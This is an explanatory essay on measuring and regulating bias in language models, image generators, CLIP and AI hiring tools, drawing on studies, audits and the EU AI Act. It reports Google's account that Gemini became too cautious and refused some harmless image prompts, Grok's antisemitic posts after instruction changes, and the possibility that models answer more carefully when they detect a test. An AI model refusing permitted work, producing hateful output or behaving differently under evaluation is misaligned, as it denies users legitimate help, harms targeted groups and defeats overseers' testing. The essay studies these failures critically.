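Human feedback made little difference to this prejudice, although it greatly improved what the models wrote when asked about African Americans directly. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5. The preprint of their study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists each model's strongest associations:

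| Model | Asked about African Americans | Shown African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

The average rating of the adjectives for the direct question rose from −0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The rating for the dialect did not change significantly, going from −1.15 to −1.03. This comparison covers only one pair of models, which may differ in more than human feedback. Larger models also showed less prejudice when asked directly but more when shown the dialect, even though they were better at processing it.

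### Dialect tests on newer models

More recent models still judge the dialect harshly. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models available early that year, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages, all written in both dialects. The table gives the average change in "yes" answers when the text was in African American English:

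| Question | Change in "yes" answers | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Is the text angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

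The largest gap is the hardest to interpret, because it concerns professional tone, which depends partly on what employers expect. A model could answer "no" because it has learned their prejudices accurately. The hireability gap is more worrying, because an employer who screened applicants with such answers would be rejecting people for their dialect. Törnberg wrote the dialect versions by adding features from a list. Hofmann and colleagues found stronger stereotyping in response to texts with more of these features, so ordinary writing with fewer of them might produce smaller gaps.

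When Törnberg changed a person's name instead of the dialect, the hiring result reversed. All 19 models were more likely to call people hireable if they had Black names (by an average of 3 points) or Arab names (8 points) than if they had white names. But 18 of the models were less likely to call people with Black names self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points. An auditor who tested only names and hiring would have found no bias against Black applicants. Törnberg suspects that developers have trained their models against the best-known test of hiring bias and overcorrected. That is plausible, but the study did not compare the models with versions from before post-training.

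The format of a test also affects how much bias it finds. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models score 2,019 pairs of tweets, each pair a tweet in two dialects, from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When DeepSeek-V3 saw both versions of a tweet together, the standardised gap between the dialects' scores was on average 52% larger than when it scored them separately. The other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and a small version of GPT-4, also showed larger gaps on most traits. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more biased results than a test of one applicant at a time would suggest.

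In the side-by-side test, naming the dialect often made the gap even larger. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the earlier finding by Hofmann and colleagues that models are more positive when race is explicit. However, Hofmann and colleagues asked models about African Americans in general, whereas this study labeled the dialect of a text that the model was judging. A model could easily praise African Americans when asked about them and still rate a text lower for being in their dialect.

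### Counting the people in generated pictures

Early tests of image generators found large skews. *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (2024) reports that women appeared in 5.55% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of a CEO and 97.22% of its pictures of a housekeeper. In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues found that simple prompts naming no group still produced racial, gender and class stereotypes. Neither the safeguards added to models such as DALL-E nor carefully written prompts reduced the problem, according to a summary in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023).

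Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, ran a similar test on two commercial generators that were current in January 2026. Each produced 400 photorealistic pictures for each of four prompts. The table gives the percentage of people whom face-analysis software labelled as men:

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
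| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

If Balestrio had combined the results from the two generators, the total would have been 38.5% men, a much milder skew than either generator had alone. A test with only the prompt "someone" would have shown that GPT Image favoured women.

The software labelled about 96% of the people in both generators' pictures as white. That figure is uncertain because Gemini's pictures of "a person" averaged about 5 on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 for the lightest skin to 10 for the darkest. Balestrio points out that make-up and warm lighting can darken the measured colour, but the software may also have labelled some people of other races as white.

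The latest comparable test, *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, made 15,000 pictures with each of three generators. It measured how far their racial mix was from the US census as:

distance = ½ × sum over racial groups of |share in pictures − share in census|

The average distance from the census was 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 Fast. A distance of 0.45 means that 45% of the pictures would have to show someone from a different group to match the census. Stable Diffusion looks worst by this measure, but the people in its pictures had the darkest and most varied skin tones. Only 172 of Imagen's 15,000 pictures showed someone classified as Black.

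The study also found a bias that counting people would miss. In all three generators, pictures of Black people resembled each other more than pictures of people in other groups did. A developer could therefore correct the number of Black people a generator shows, and it could still produce much the same face repeatedly. This result depends on face-comparison software, which may be worse at telling Black faces apart.

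One way to check software that scores generated faces is to run it on photographs of real people. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison et al., 2026) used three programs to score the attractiveness of 51,300 faces from 27 generators. One program scored generated White faces 0.61 standard deviations above generated Black faces, but the gap for photographs was only 0.23. A fixed preference in the program would have affected both comparisons equally, so it cannot explain the whole gap among generated faces. The other two programs also produced larger gaps for generated faces than for photographs.

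### Changing the name 1.9 billion times

The names of politicians, countries and companies can change a model's answer, just as the names of social groups can. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, January 2026) describes a test that substitutes such names into otherwise identical sentences. For each of 12 tasks, such as judging credibility or financial risk, GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences with a blank for the name. Each sentence contained enough information to settle the answer. For example, if X's funding claims collapse when partners try to verify them, X is not credible, whether X is Sweden or Algeria.

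The team filled the blanks with 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and a full list of countries and territories. They used 16 models, three languages and four styles of prompt, which gave about 1.9 billion data points. Each possible answer had a weight, positive if it was favourable and negative if not, and the team multiplied these weights by the model's probabilities to score a name in a sentence. They then calculated:

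bias score = (score for this name − average for all names) ÷ standard deviation across names

Sweden's average score over all the sentences and tasks was +0.62 and North Korea's was −1.26, while Jacinda Ardern averaged +0.55 and Donald Trump −0.87. Models generally favoured centrist and left-wing politicians over right-wing ones, women over men, and Western countries and companies over those of the Global South. The results also varied by task. Israel averaged +0.15 on three tasks but −0.43 when the models had to detect breaches of international law.

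Using Russian or Chinese made the biases smaller but did not reverse them. Russian and Chinese names scored slightly lower in their own languages than in English. Larger models were more biased than smaller ones. Instruction tuning reduced the biases but did not change their direction.

These scores show which names tend to do better or worse, but not how many answers would change. Suppose a model assigns the right answer a probability of 99% for almost every name and 98.9% for one. That name could have a very low bias score even though the model always chooses the right answer. The scores are also relative, so some names will be below average in any model whose outputs vary with the name.

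Invented sentences might not produce the same biases as real ones, so Elbouanani and colleagues repeated the test with news articles, tweets, financial texts and fact-checked statements. For two versions of Llama 3 70B, the bias scores from real and invented text correlated at 0.74 to 0.98. These correlations are reassuring, but GPT-5.1 wrote the invented sentences and also rewrote some of the real ones to remove clues to who they were about, so the real text was less natural than it seems. The comparison also included no dataset about countries, even though countries produced some of the study's most striking results.

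The audit covers only open-weight models because the team could not afford so many queries to commercial ones. Outsiders can run substitution tests on closed models, as Törnberg did with about four million answers, but they must pay for every answer.

### How much the wording matters

A model can pass a bias test and fail a slightly different version of it. Each question in the BBNLI test pairs a factual statement with a generalisation about a group, and the model must judge whether the statement implies the generalisation, contradicts it or leaves it open. The correct answer is always the third. *Keeping Up with the Language Models* (Baldini, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) found that four older models answered about 95% of the questions correctly, which suggested that they had little bias.

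The team then had another language model suggest replacements for words in the generalisations. They kept the new questions that at least one of three models got wrong, and checked them by hand. Average accuracy across the four models fell to 57.5%. Some of this fall was inevitable, since the team had selected questions that models got wrong. But ALBERT, which they had not used to select questions, scored only 68.9%.

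Not all of these mistakes were due to bias. One model wrongly labeled a statement about the racial wealth gap as contradicting the claim that white people live in clean and stable households. It gave the same wrong answer when the claim was about Black people, so the mistake did not depend on which group the claim named. A test that counted every error as bias would overstate how biased the model is.

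Subtracting one kind of error from another can hide bias. ALBERT's mistakes agreed with a stereotype on 15.4% of the questions and went against one on 15.7%, so its overall score was close to zero. The BBQ benchmark's score has the same weakness. Baldini and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of error separately and comparing the model's answers within each pair of questions.

Prompt instructions can also change the result. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced dialect bias in Claude Haiku and Phi-4 Mini but increased it in Llama 3.2, according to *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026).

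A good score on a standard test may be a poor guide to how a model will treat people in ordinary use. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, describe work by Bai and colleagues in which GPT-4 showed little or no bias on the BBQ benchmark but significant bias on subtler tests, most severely about race. Elbouanani and colleagues make a similar point about political questionnaires, since a model's answers need not predict how it will summarise the news. Well-known questions may also have appeared in a model's training data, or may lead the model to detect that it is being tested and answer more carefully than it would for a customer.

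### Finding the cause

Output tests rarely identify what produced a bias. Alvero and colleagues used automated measures to compare the attractiveness of generated faces and photographs, and found that the gap fell from 1.15 standard deviations in GPT Image 1.5 to 0.65 in GPT Image 2. They could not tell what caused the drop, because new releases can differ in training data, filtering, preference tuning and design all at once. The gap fell much less in human ratings, so the automated measures may overstate the change.

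Comparing outputs with labour statistics doesn't identify the cause of a bias either. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) distinguishes five ways outputs can relate to these statistics, such as exaggerating the workforce's skews or showing one group too often across all jobs, but each pattern could have several causes.

A data auditor can reasonably reply that only access to the data lets a developer trace a bias to its source and prevent it. Prejudice against African American English has several plausible sources. Hofmann and colleagues point to web pages that mock the dialect, and to human-feedback datasets with no examples that would teach a model to treat it and standard English equally. Deas and colleagues found that many filters disproportionately remove text in the dialect, and Haq and Saldías cite evidence that reward models often score standard English higher. A developer might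 need to delete the mockery, keep more genuine writing in the dialect or change the feedback, and a researcher who sees only the model's answers cannot tell which would work.

Kondapally and colleagues tried to reduce the bias without tracing its source. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give each tweet in African American English the same scores that the model had given its translation. When the model scored tweets separately, the gap shrank for about half of the traits but grew for others, including intelligence and articulation. Results were also mixed when the model was given the tweets side by side. The study tested only one method on one small model, but it gives some support to the view that developers need to understand a bias before they can remove it.

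Access to the data might not be enough either. A collection of web text contains countless possible biases, and Hofmann and colleagues' test gave auditors a good reason to look for this one. Access to the model can also narrow the search. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared neutral, feminine and masculine versions of the same prompts at three stages: the numbers that represent the prompt, the removal of noise, and the finished picture. The gender bias was already present at the first stage, before image generation began. This was true of both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, which use different text encoders. An auditor could look for the cause in LAION's public dataset, which was used to train version 2's encoder, but the training data for version 1.4's CLIP encoder is not public.

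## How the product and its use change the bias

An auditor who traced a bias to its source would still not know whom it will harm, because companies put the same model into very different products. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use "deployment bias" to mean a mismatch between the problem a model is meant to solve and how people actually use it. Their example is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Courts may also use its scores to help set the length of a sentence, even though the likelihood of a future crime does not determine what punishment a past crime deserves.

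They describe the last step with a function, h:

decision = h(prediction, other information)

Developers usually test the predictions, but the harm depends on how a judge, a recruiter or an institution uses them. Suppose the software overestimates the risk for one group. If a court uses the scores to offer people help with housing and work, that group gets extra help. If it uses them to set sentences, people in that group spend extra time in prison, even though the training data and the weights are the same.

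### The labels people give CLIP

CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the best match from a list of labels that the user supplies. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) tested how much the list matters. Most of them worked at OpenAI, which developed CLIP. They had it classify 10,000 faces from FairFace using 21 labels: 14 combinations of race and gender, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

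CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of the pictures overall, but to 14.4% of those of Black people and less than 8% of those of every other group. It gave a crime label to 16.5% of pictures of men and 9.8% of pictures of women. By race, crime labels were most common for White people (24.9%) and Indian people (24.4%), compared with 16.4% for Black people and 1.3% for East Asian people. In LAION-400M, by contrast, Girrbach and colleagues found that crime words appeared disproportionately with Black people and less often than expected with White people. CLIP's training captions are not public and may have had a different pattern.

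People under 20 were the most likely to get either kind of label, so the team added one more label, "child", and ran the test again. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, gives the share of each age group that received a crime-related or non-human label:

| Age | Original labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
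| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Adding the label "child" cut the rate for young children by almost nine-tenths, but it did not change the model or remove any of its associations. Suppose a picture of a boy has a similarity of 0.24 to "thief" and 0.23 to "Latino man", so CLIP returns "thief". Adding "child", with a similarity of 0.28, changes the answer but leaves the other two scores as they were. The problem could return if a shop later gave CLIP only the labels "customer" and "thief".

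Users also choose how confident CLIP must be before a label counts. Agarwal and colleagues tried two thresholds when using CLIP to label photographs of members of the US Congress from a list of 300 occupations. At a threshold of 4%, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A photo archive that stores every plausible tag would therefore include stereotypes that a product with a higher threshold would not show.

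Newer models do better on part of the label test. *DataComp* (2023) reports that its best CLIP-type models gave non-human labels to at most 0.1% of any group, but still labelled a significant share of people as criminals. This test used separate lists for crime terms and non-human terms, so its results are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

### Rewriting prompts for image generators

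A company can also change what reaches the model. In 2022, OpenAI announced a technique intended to make DALL-E 2's pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. OpenAI applied it at the system level when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". This change was separate from the company's earlier work on filtering and reweighting the training data.

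In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The announcement gives no starting figure, so the share could have risen from 2% to 24%, or from 8% to 96%. It can't have started much above 8%, because 12 times that is close to 100%, so the original pictures must have seemed very uniform. But the evaluation doesn't show how varied the pictures became, or whether they came to resemble the world's population.

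According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the image generator by default tended to show people who looked white, female and young. ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts before sending them to the generator, and OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that the rewritten prompts would describe a wider range of people. Developers could also reach the generator through a programming interface, which in some cases had different safeguards, so an output test of one route would not necessarily apply to the other.

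OpenAI scored several set-ups on how well the rewritten prompts matched the behaviour it wanted. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Untuned instructions scored 60.8 and tuned ones 64.0. Adding a second model to rewrite the prompt again raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the set-up that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and the user's experience, so the variety of the pictures depended partly on how long the company thought people would wait for them.

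Rewriting also caused new errors. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to nonhuman things. Describing one person could also change how another looked. In a prompt about a violinist and a guitarist, calling the guitarist Asian made the violinist look Asian, but calling the guitarist African had no such effect.

### Gemini's historical pictures

Google had tried to make its Gemini chatbot show a range of people, but in February 2024 users posted pictures it had generated of German soldiers from 1943 who were Black or Asian. Google then stopped the app from generating people. In the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president, wrote that Google had built the feature on a model called Imagen 2 and tuned it to work well for users all over the world. Someone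 who asks for football players, for example, probably wants to see more than one ethnicity.

Raghavan said the tuning had failed to allow for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, and that the model had gradually become too cautious, refusing some harmless prompts altogether. Google had not intended Gemini to refuse to show any particular group.

The case shows how poorly a count of the training data can predict what a product does. If most pictures of soldiers in Imagen's data showed white men, an auditor would have warned that Gemini would show too few other people. That warning might have been right for present-day soldiers, but the skewed data would have represented German soldiers in 1943 more accurately than the correction did.

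The Google case is less clear evidence about a fixed set of weights than the DALL-E cases. Raghavan says Google "tuned" the feature but doesn't say how, so the company may have changed the model, the prompts or both.

### Grok's instructions

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The posts came shortly after two separate changes to the chatbot's instructions.

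The first was public. The weekend before the posts, xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The company removed the line on Tuesday 8 July, the day of the posts. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the new instructions also told Grok to assume media viewpoints were biased.

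xAI later blamed the second change. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. They stayed active for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find out which lines were responsible, and the programmer Simon Willison reproduced its findings in a post that month. Willison (2025) quotes three sets of lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and keep things engaging. It is easy to see how these could combine badly, since a chatbot that copies the tone of an extremist's post will sound like an extremist.

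KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports that xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". That claim is too strong, because although the experiments are good evidence that the old lines set off the posts, the content still had to come from the model. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he was not surprised, given that developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data. In PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, said both that Grok had learned partly from posts on X and that a single sentence of instructions can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds.

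Giving the same instructions to several models trained on different data could separate the effect of the instructions from that of Grok's training. If all the models produced antisemitic posts, the instructions would matter most, and if only Grok did, its training would. xAI described no such comparison in its statement. It is also unclear from the statement how much the weekend's changes contributed, since they overlapped with the old instructions for part of the 16 hours.

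An audit of Grok's training data might well have found antisemitic text. But that text was already there the week before Grok started producing antisemitic output, so nobody could have used the audit to predict when the change would happen.

### Recruiters who follow biased advice

Many companies have a person make the final decision, partly in the hope that they will catch a model's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) tested whether people catch racial bias when they screen job applicants. Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 528 people online in the United States and gave each a job description and five CVs. Two belonged to white men and two to men who were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and was included to hide the study's purpose. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview.

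Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose either two white men and one other candidate, or one white man and two others. The team measured how often people chose the white majority. Each participant did the task four times, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The bias matched common stereotypes about race and status for some participants and reversed them for others.

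The recommendations were simulated, but the team took the moderate level of bias from a test of how three real language models ranked CVs. The results for eight high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, were:

| Advice | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants choosing mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% |
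| Moderately favours white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Moderately favours the others | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Recommends only white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Recommends only the others | 0% | 9.3% |

People reproduced moderate bias almost exactly. When the bias was total, they followed it about 90% of the time for these jobs and about 85% of the time for low-status ones, such as housekeeper. They showed no significant racial preference without advice, so the advice introduced the bias. Suresh and Guttag's formal account attributes deployment bias to what people add to a model's predictions, but here the bias persisted because people changed so little of the advice.

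Doubting the advice did not reliably protect people from it. When it recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, participants who called it poor quality were still 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates. Those who said the advice was unimportant shifted by 4 points on average when severe bias matched a stereotype, but by 49.3 points when it went against one. They may have recognised the bias when it matched a familiar stereotype and missed it when it did not.

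A recommendation is also easiest to follow when the candidates are equally qualified, because the employer loses nothing by following it. A recruiter might overrule a tool that preferred a clearly worse candidate, but the experiment did not test that. Few of the participants probably had much at stake, and the largest group (39.2%) had only a little experience of hiring or managing people. Still, real recruiters also have to choose between many similar CVs with little time to read them, and a small bias in the tool would go unchecked in those decisions.

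University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. The paper itself gives weaker support for this. Task order had a significant effect, which differed between high- and low-status jobs, but no comparison between particular conditions was significant. The test might help, but employers should not rely on it.

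### What New York's hiring audits measure

Few laws require audits of AI hiring tools, as Wilson and Caliskan (2025) note in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. One exception is New York City's Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias and the findings are public, according to *BiasLab* (2026). The audit covers the tool's results and need not cover the data behind them.

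The city's rules tell the auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor has to do this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The combined figures can matter a great deal, as in this invented example with 100 applicants in each group:

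| Group | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 40 | 1.00 |
| White women | 24 | 0.60 |
| Black men | 24 | 0.60 |
| Black women | 40 | 1.00 |

The tool selects 64 of 200 men and 64 of 200 women, so the impact ratio by sex is 1. The ratio by race is also 1. Only the figures for sex and race combined show that the tool selects white women and Black men much less often. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though the employer could still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

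A good impact ratio does not mean that a hiring tool works, since a tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that bias audits have let vendors avoid harder questions about validity, meaning whether their tools can predict who will do a job well. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of validity. When journalists tested a video-interview tool called Retorio, it gave the same candidate a much higher score after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. The impact ratio would not reveal the bookshelf problem if bookshelves were equally common in every group.

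Under the city's rules, the law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. A recruiter who treats the score as one factor among several needs no audit. In GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates*, Wilson points out that this kind of exemption could make selections more biased, since people sometimes trust technology more than they trust other people. In the later experiment, participants who called the advice unimportant could still follow it closely, so an employer might sincerely describe a tool as a minor factor and be wrong.

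The rules let an employer that has never used a tool rely on an audit of its results with other employers' applicants. But a tool that treats groups equally when it screens accountants at one company may not do so when it screens warehouse staff at another, where the applicants and the job description are different.

### What the EU requires of the data

The European Union's AI Act instead regulates the data directly. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, which include tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Developers must document where their data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it. They must also look for biases that could harm people's safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and work to prevent and reduce them. They have to identify any gaps in the data, which must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible,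 complete and free of errors.

The data duties in Article 10 of the EU AI Act depend on the system's intended purpose. The data have to suit the place and setting in which people will use the system, so a dataset that is adequate for hiring nurses in Portugal may be inadequate for hiring drivers in Finland. In effect, Article 10 requires a data audit that starts from the system's intended use.

None of this binds developers of hiring tools yet. Article 10 was due to apply to them from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

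It is also uncertain how far Article 10 covers the pretraining data of a model that somebody else developed. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties to publish a summary of their training content and to keep technical documents for regulators that describe any methods they used to detect bias in the data. An employer could not learn from a summary of sources how often the data link women with nursing.

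Representative data may not be enough to remove bias. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague whose hiring tool rarely recommends women also adds more data about women, but nothing changes, because the tool learns from managers' ratings and the managers rated women lower. Article 10 requires developers to examine their labels as well as the makeup of their data, so a careful audit should catch the problem, but only if the auditor asks what the ratings measure.

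The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the people responsible must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that awareness will often not be enough, because most participants followed the recommendations even when these favoured only one racial group.

### Too many uses to test

A developer can reasonably object that nobody could test a general model in every product. CLIP accepts any list of labels, and a chatbot accepts any instructions. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such models have a wide and unpredictable range of uses, and that many of their abilities become clear only when someone tests for them. On this view, it makes more sense to audit the data and the weights, since they are the same for everyone.

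Sivakumar and colleagues found that a model's occupational biases kept much the same pattern with or without a prompt, so one test can be used to warn many users about the direction of a bias. But the test doesn't measure harm, because a product can reduce the bias or overcorrect for it, as the rewriting of requests in DALL-E and Gemini shows.

Developers do not need to test every use equally. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* suggests finding out early where a model works badly, building shared sets of tests, and identifying sensitive tasks that may need policymakers' attention. It adds that some uses may be inappropriate however well the model performs. Similarly, under the EU's list of high-risk uses, a tool that ranks job applicants gets far more scrutiny than one that sorts holiday photographs, even if both contain the same model.

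Developers and the companies that use their models can also divide the work. An employer knows its job descriptions, its applicants and how its recruiters use a score, and the developer of the underlying model knows none of these. Under the AI Act, a company that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider, including those in Article 10. The testing then falls to a company that knows how the system will be used but may not have the money or the data to test it fully. A small firm that builds a screening tool on a commercial model can run hundreds of CVs through it, but it can't inspect the model's training data.

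Some failures will get past any test before release, so Narayanan puts more weight on explanations and appeals for individual decisions. In the Netherlands, a system wrongly accused people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Narayanan treats this as a failure of procedure because people had too little chance to challenge the accusations. An appeal can uncover an error that nobody thought to test for, but only after the error has hurt someone, and only if that person knows a machine was involved.

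Changes to a product are easier to test than the whole range of its uses. A company could keep a fixed set of a few hundred provocative posts and run them through its chatbot whenever it edits the instructions or the code around them. This would cost very little compared with training and would have had a good chance of catching Grok's behaviour before the public saw it. After the episode, xAI published Grok's new system prompt, which is far easier for outsiders to read than its training data. But a published prompt helps only if it is the one in use, and on 7 July the harmful lines came from old code that xAI had not meant to run.

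## Who is affected, and who decides what counts as bias

A company that tests its chatbot before every change still has to decide which answers count as biased. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a case where people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a bank's algorithm is biased. The algorithm approves loans less often for members of an ethnic minority than for the dominant group. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority does worse on those measures because of discrimination in education, housing and work. One person may call the algorithm unbiased because it predicts repayment accurately, while another may call it biased because it adds to racial inequality in wealth.

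The argument that nobody can define bias from data alone has three premises:

1. To call a skew a bias, in the moral sense, is to say that it harms or wrongs someone.
2. Whether a skew harms people depends partly on their social position, meaning their place in relations of power.
3. A dataset shows who appears and alongside what, but not what happens to those people when someone uses a system built on it.

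If these claims are true, a count can reveal a skew but cannot show that it is unjust. Stinson's example of alphabetical order supports the claim about social position, since some children missed two weeks of school because of the same sorting that did exam candidates no harm. Gebru's 2020 reply to LeCun made a similar point about harm. A defender of data audits can accept all of this, because counting may still be the best way to find the source of a harm once somebody has identified it. It is harder to determine who is well placed to identify the harm.

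### Standpoint theory

According to standpoint theory, which comes from feminist philosophy and sociology, what people know depends on their social position, and people with little power often understand an unjust arrangement better than those who benefit from it. For example, an office cleaner has to learn the manager's habits, but the manager may never learn the cleaner's name.

The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins distinguishes knowledge, which people can get from books, from wisdom, which comes from lived experience. Collins writes that "wisdom is essential for the survival of the subordinate". Birhane (2021) applies this idea to AI in *Algorithmic injustice*. Most people who build AI systems belong to privileged groups, so they rarely experience the harms these systems cause and are poorly equipped to recognise them.

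Under the strongest form of the theory, affected people would be the final judges of what is harmful. A more modest claim is only that they notice harms others miss, so research should start with them. This claim is easier to test, because researchers can check whether people in different positions notice different things.

### What 146 papers meant by "bias"

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on social bias in language technology, all that they knew of up to May 2020. They recorded which harms each paper gave as its motivation and which harms its methods addressed. A paper could fall into several categories:

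| Category | Papers motivated by it | Papers with a method for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

Many authors justified measuring stereotypes in word embeddings by saying that the stereotypes might affect CV screening, but they did not test any CV screening. This omission matters because, in later experiments by Steed and colleagues, large changes to a model's intrinsic bias barely affected their occupation classifier.

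Papers also used the same term for different problems. "Racial bias" could mean that a model placed African American names closer to unpleasant words, or that a toxicity detector rated tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first problem concerns how a model represents people, and the second can silence the people who write the tweets. A developer could fix either one without fixing the other.

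Blodgett and colleagues consider it a value judgement to call a system biased, so they conclude that researchers should say what is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They say researchers should also learn from the experience of the people affected and draw on work from other fields about language and social hierarchy. Otherwise, they warn, researchers risk measuring whatever is convenient instead of what matters most.

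Of six earlier papers on African American English, four reported only that software worked less well on it. The other two described the harm a toxicity detector's mistakes can do, which includes lowering people's opinion of the dialect, removing its speakers' posts, and pushing those speakers to write differently. Blodgett and colleagues add that schools and landlords already penalise these speakers, and that courts misunderstand or disbelieve their testimony. If a filter wrongly removed 5% of posts in African American English and 5% of posts full of chemists' jargon, the error rates would be equal, but only the speakers of African American English would also face prejudice against their language elsewhere.

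In *Race After Technology*, Ruha Benjamin tells the story of an Apple employee who was working on speech recognition for Australian, Singaporean and Indian English and asked about African American English. The employee's boss replied, "Well, Apple products are for the premium market." This is a single anecdote, but it shows that an audit that counts recordings would reveal that the dialect was missing, but not that somebody had decided its speakers were not worth serving.

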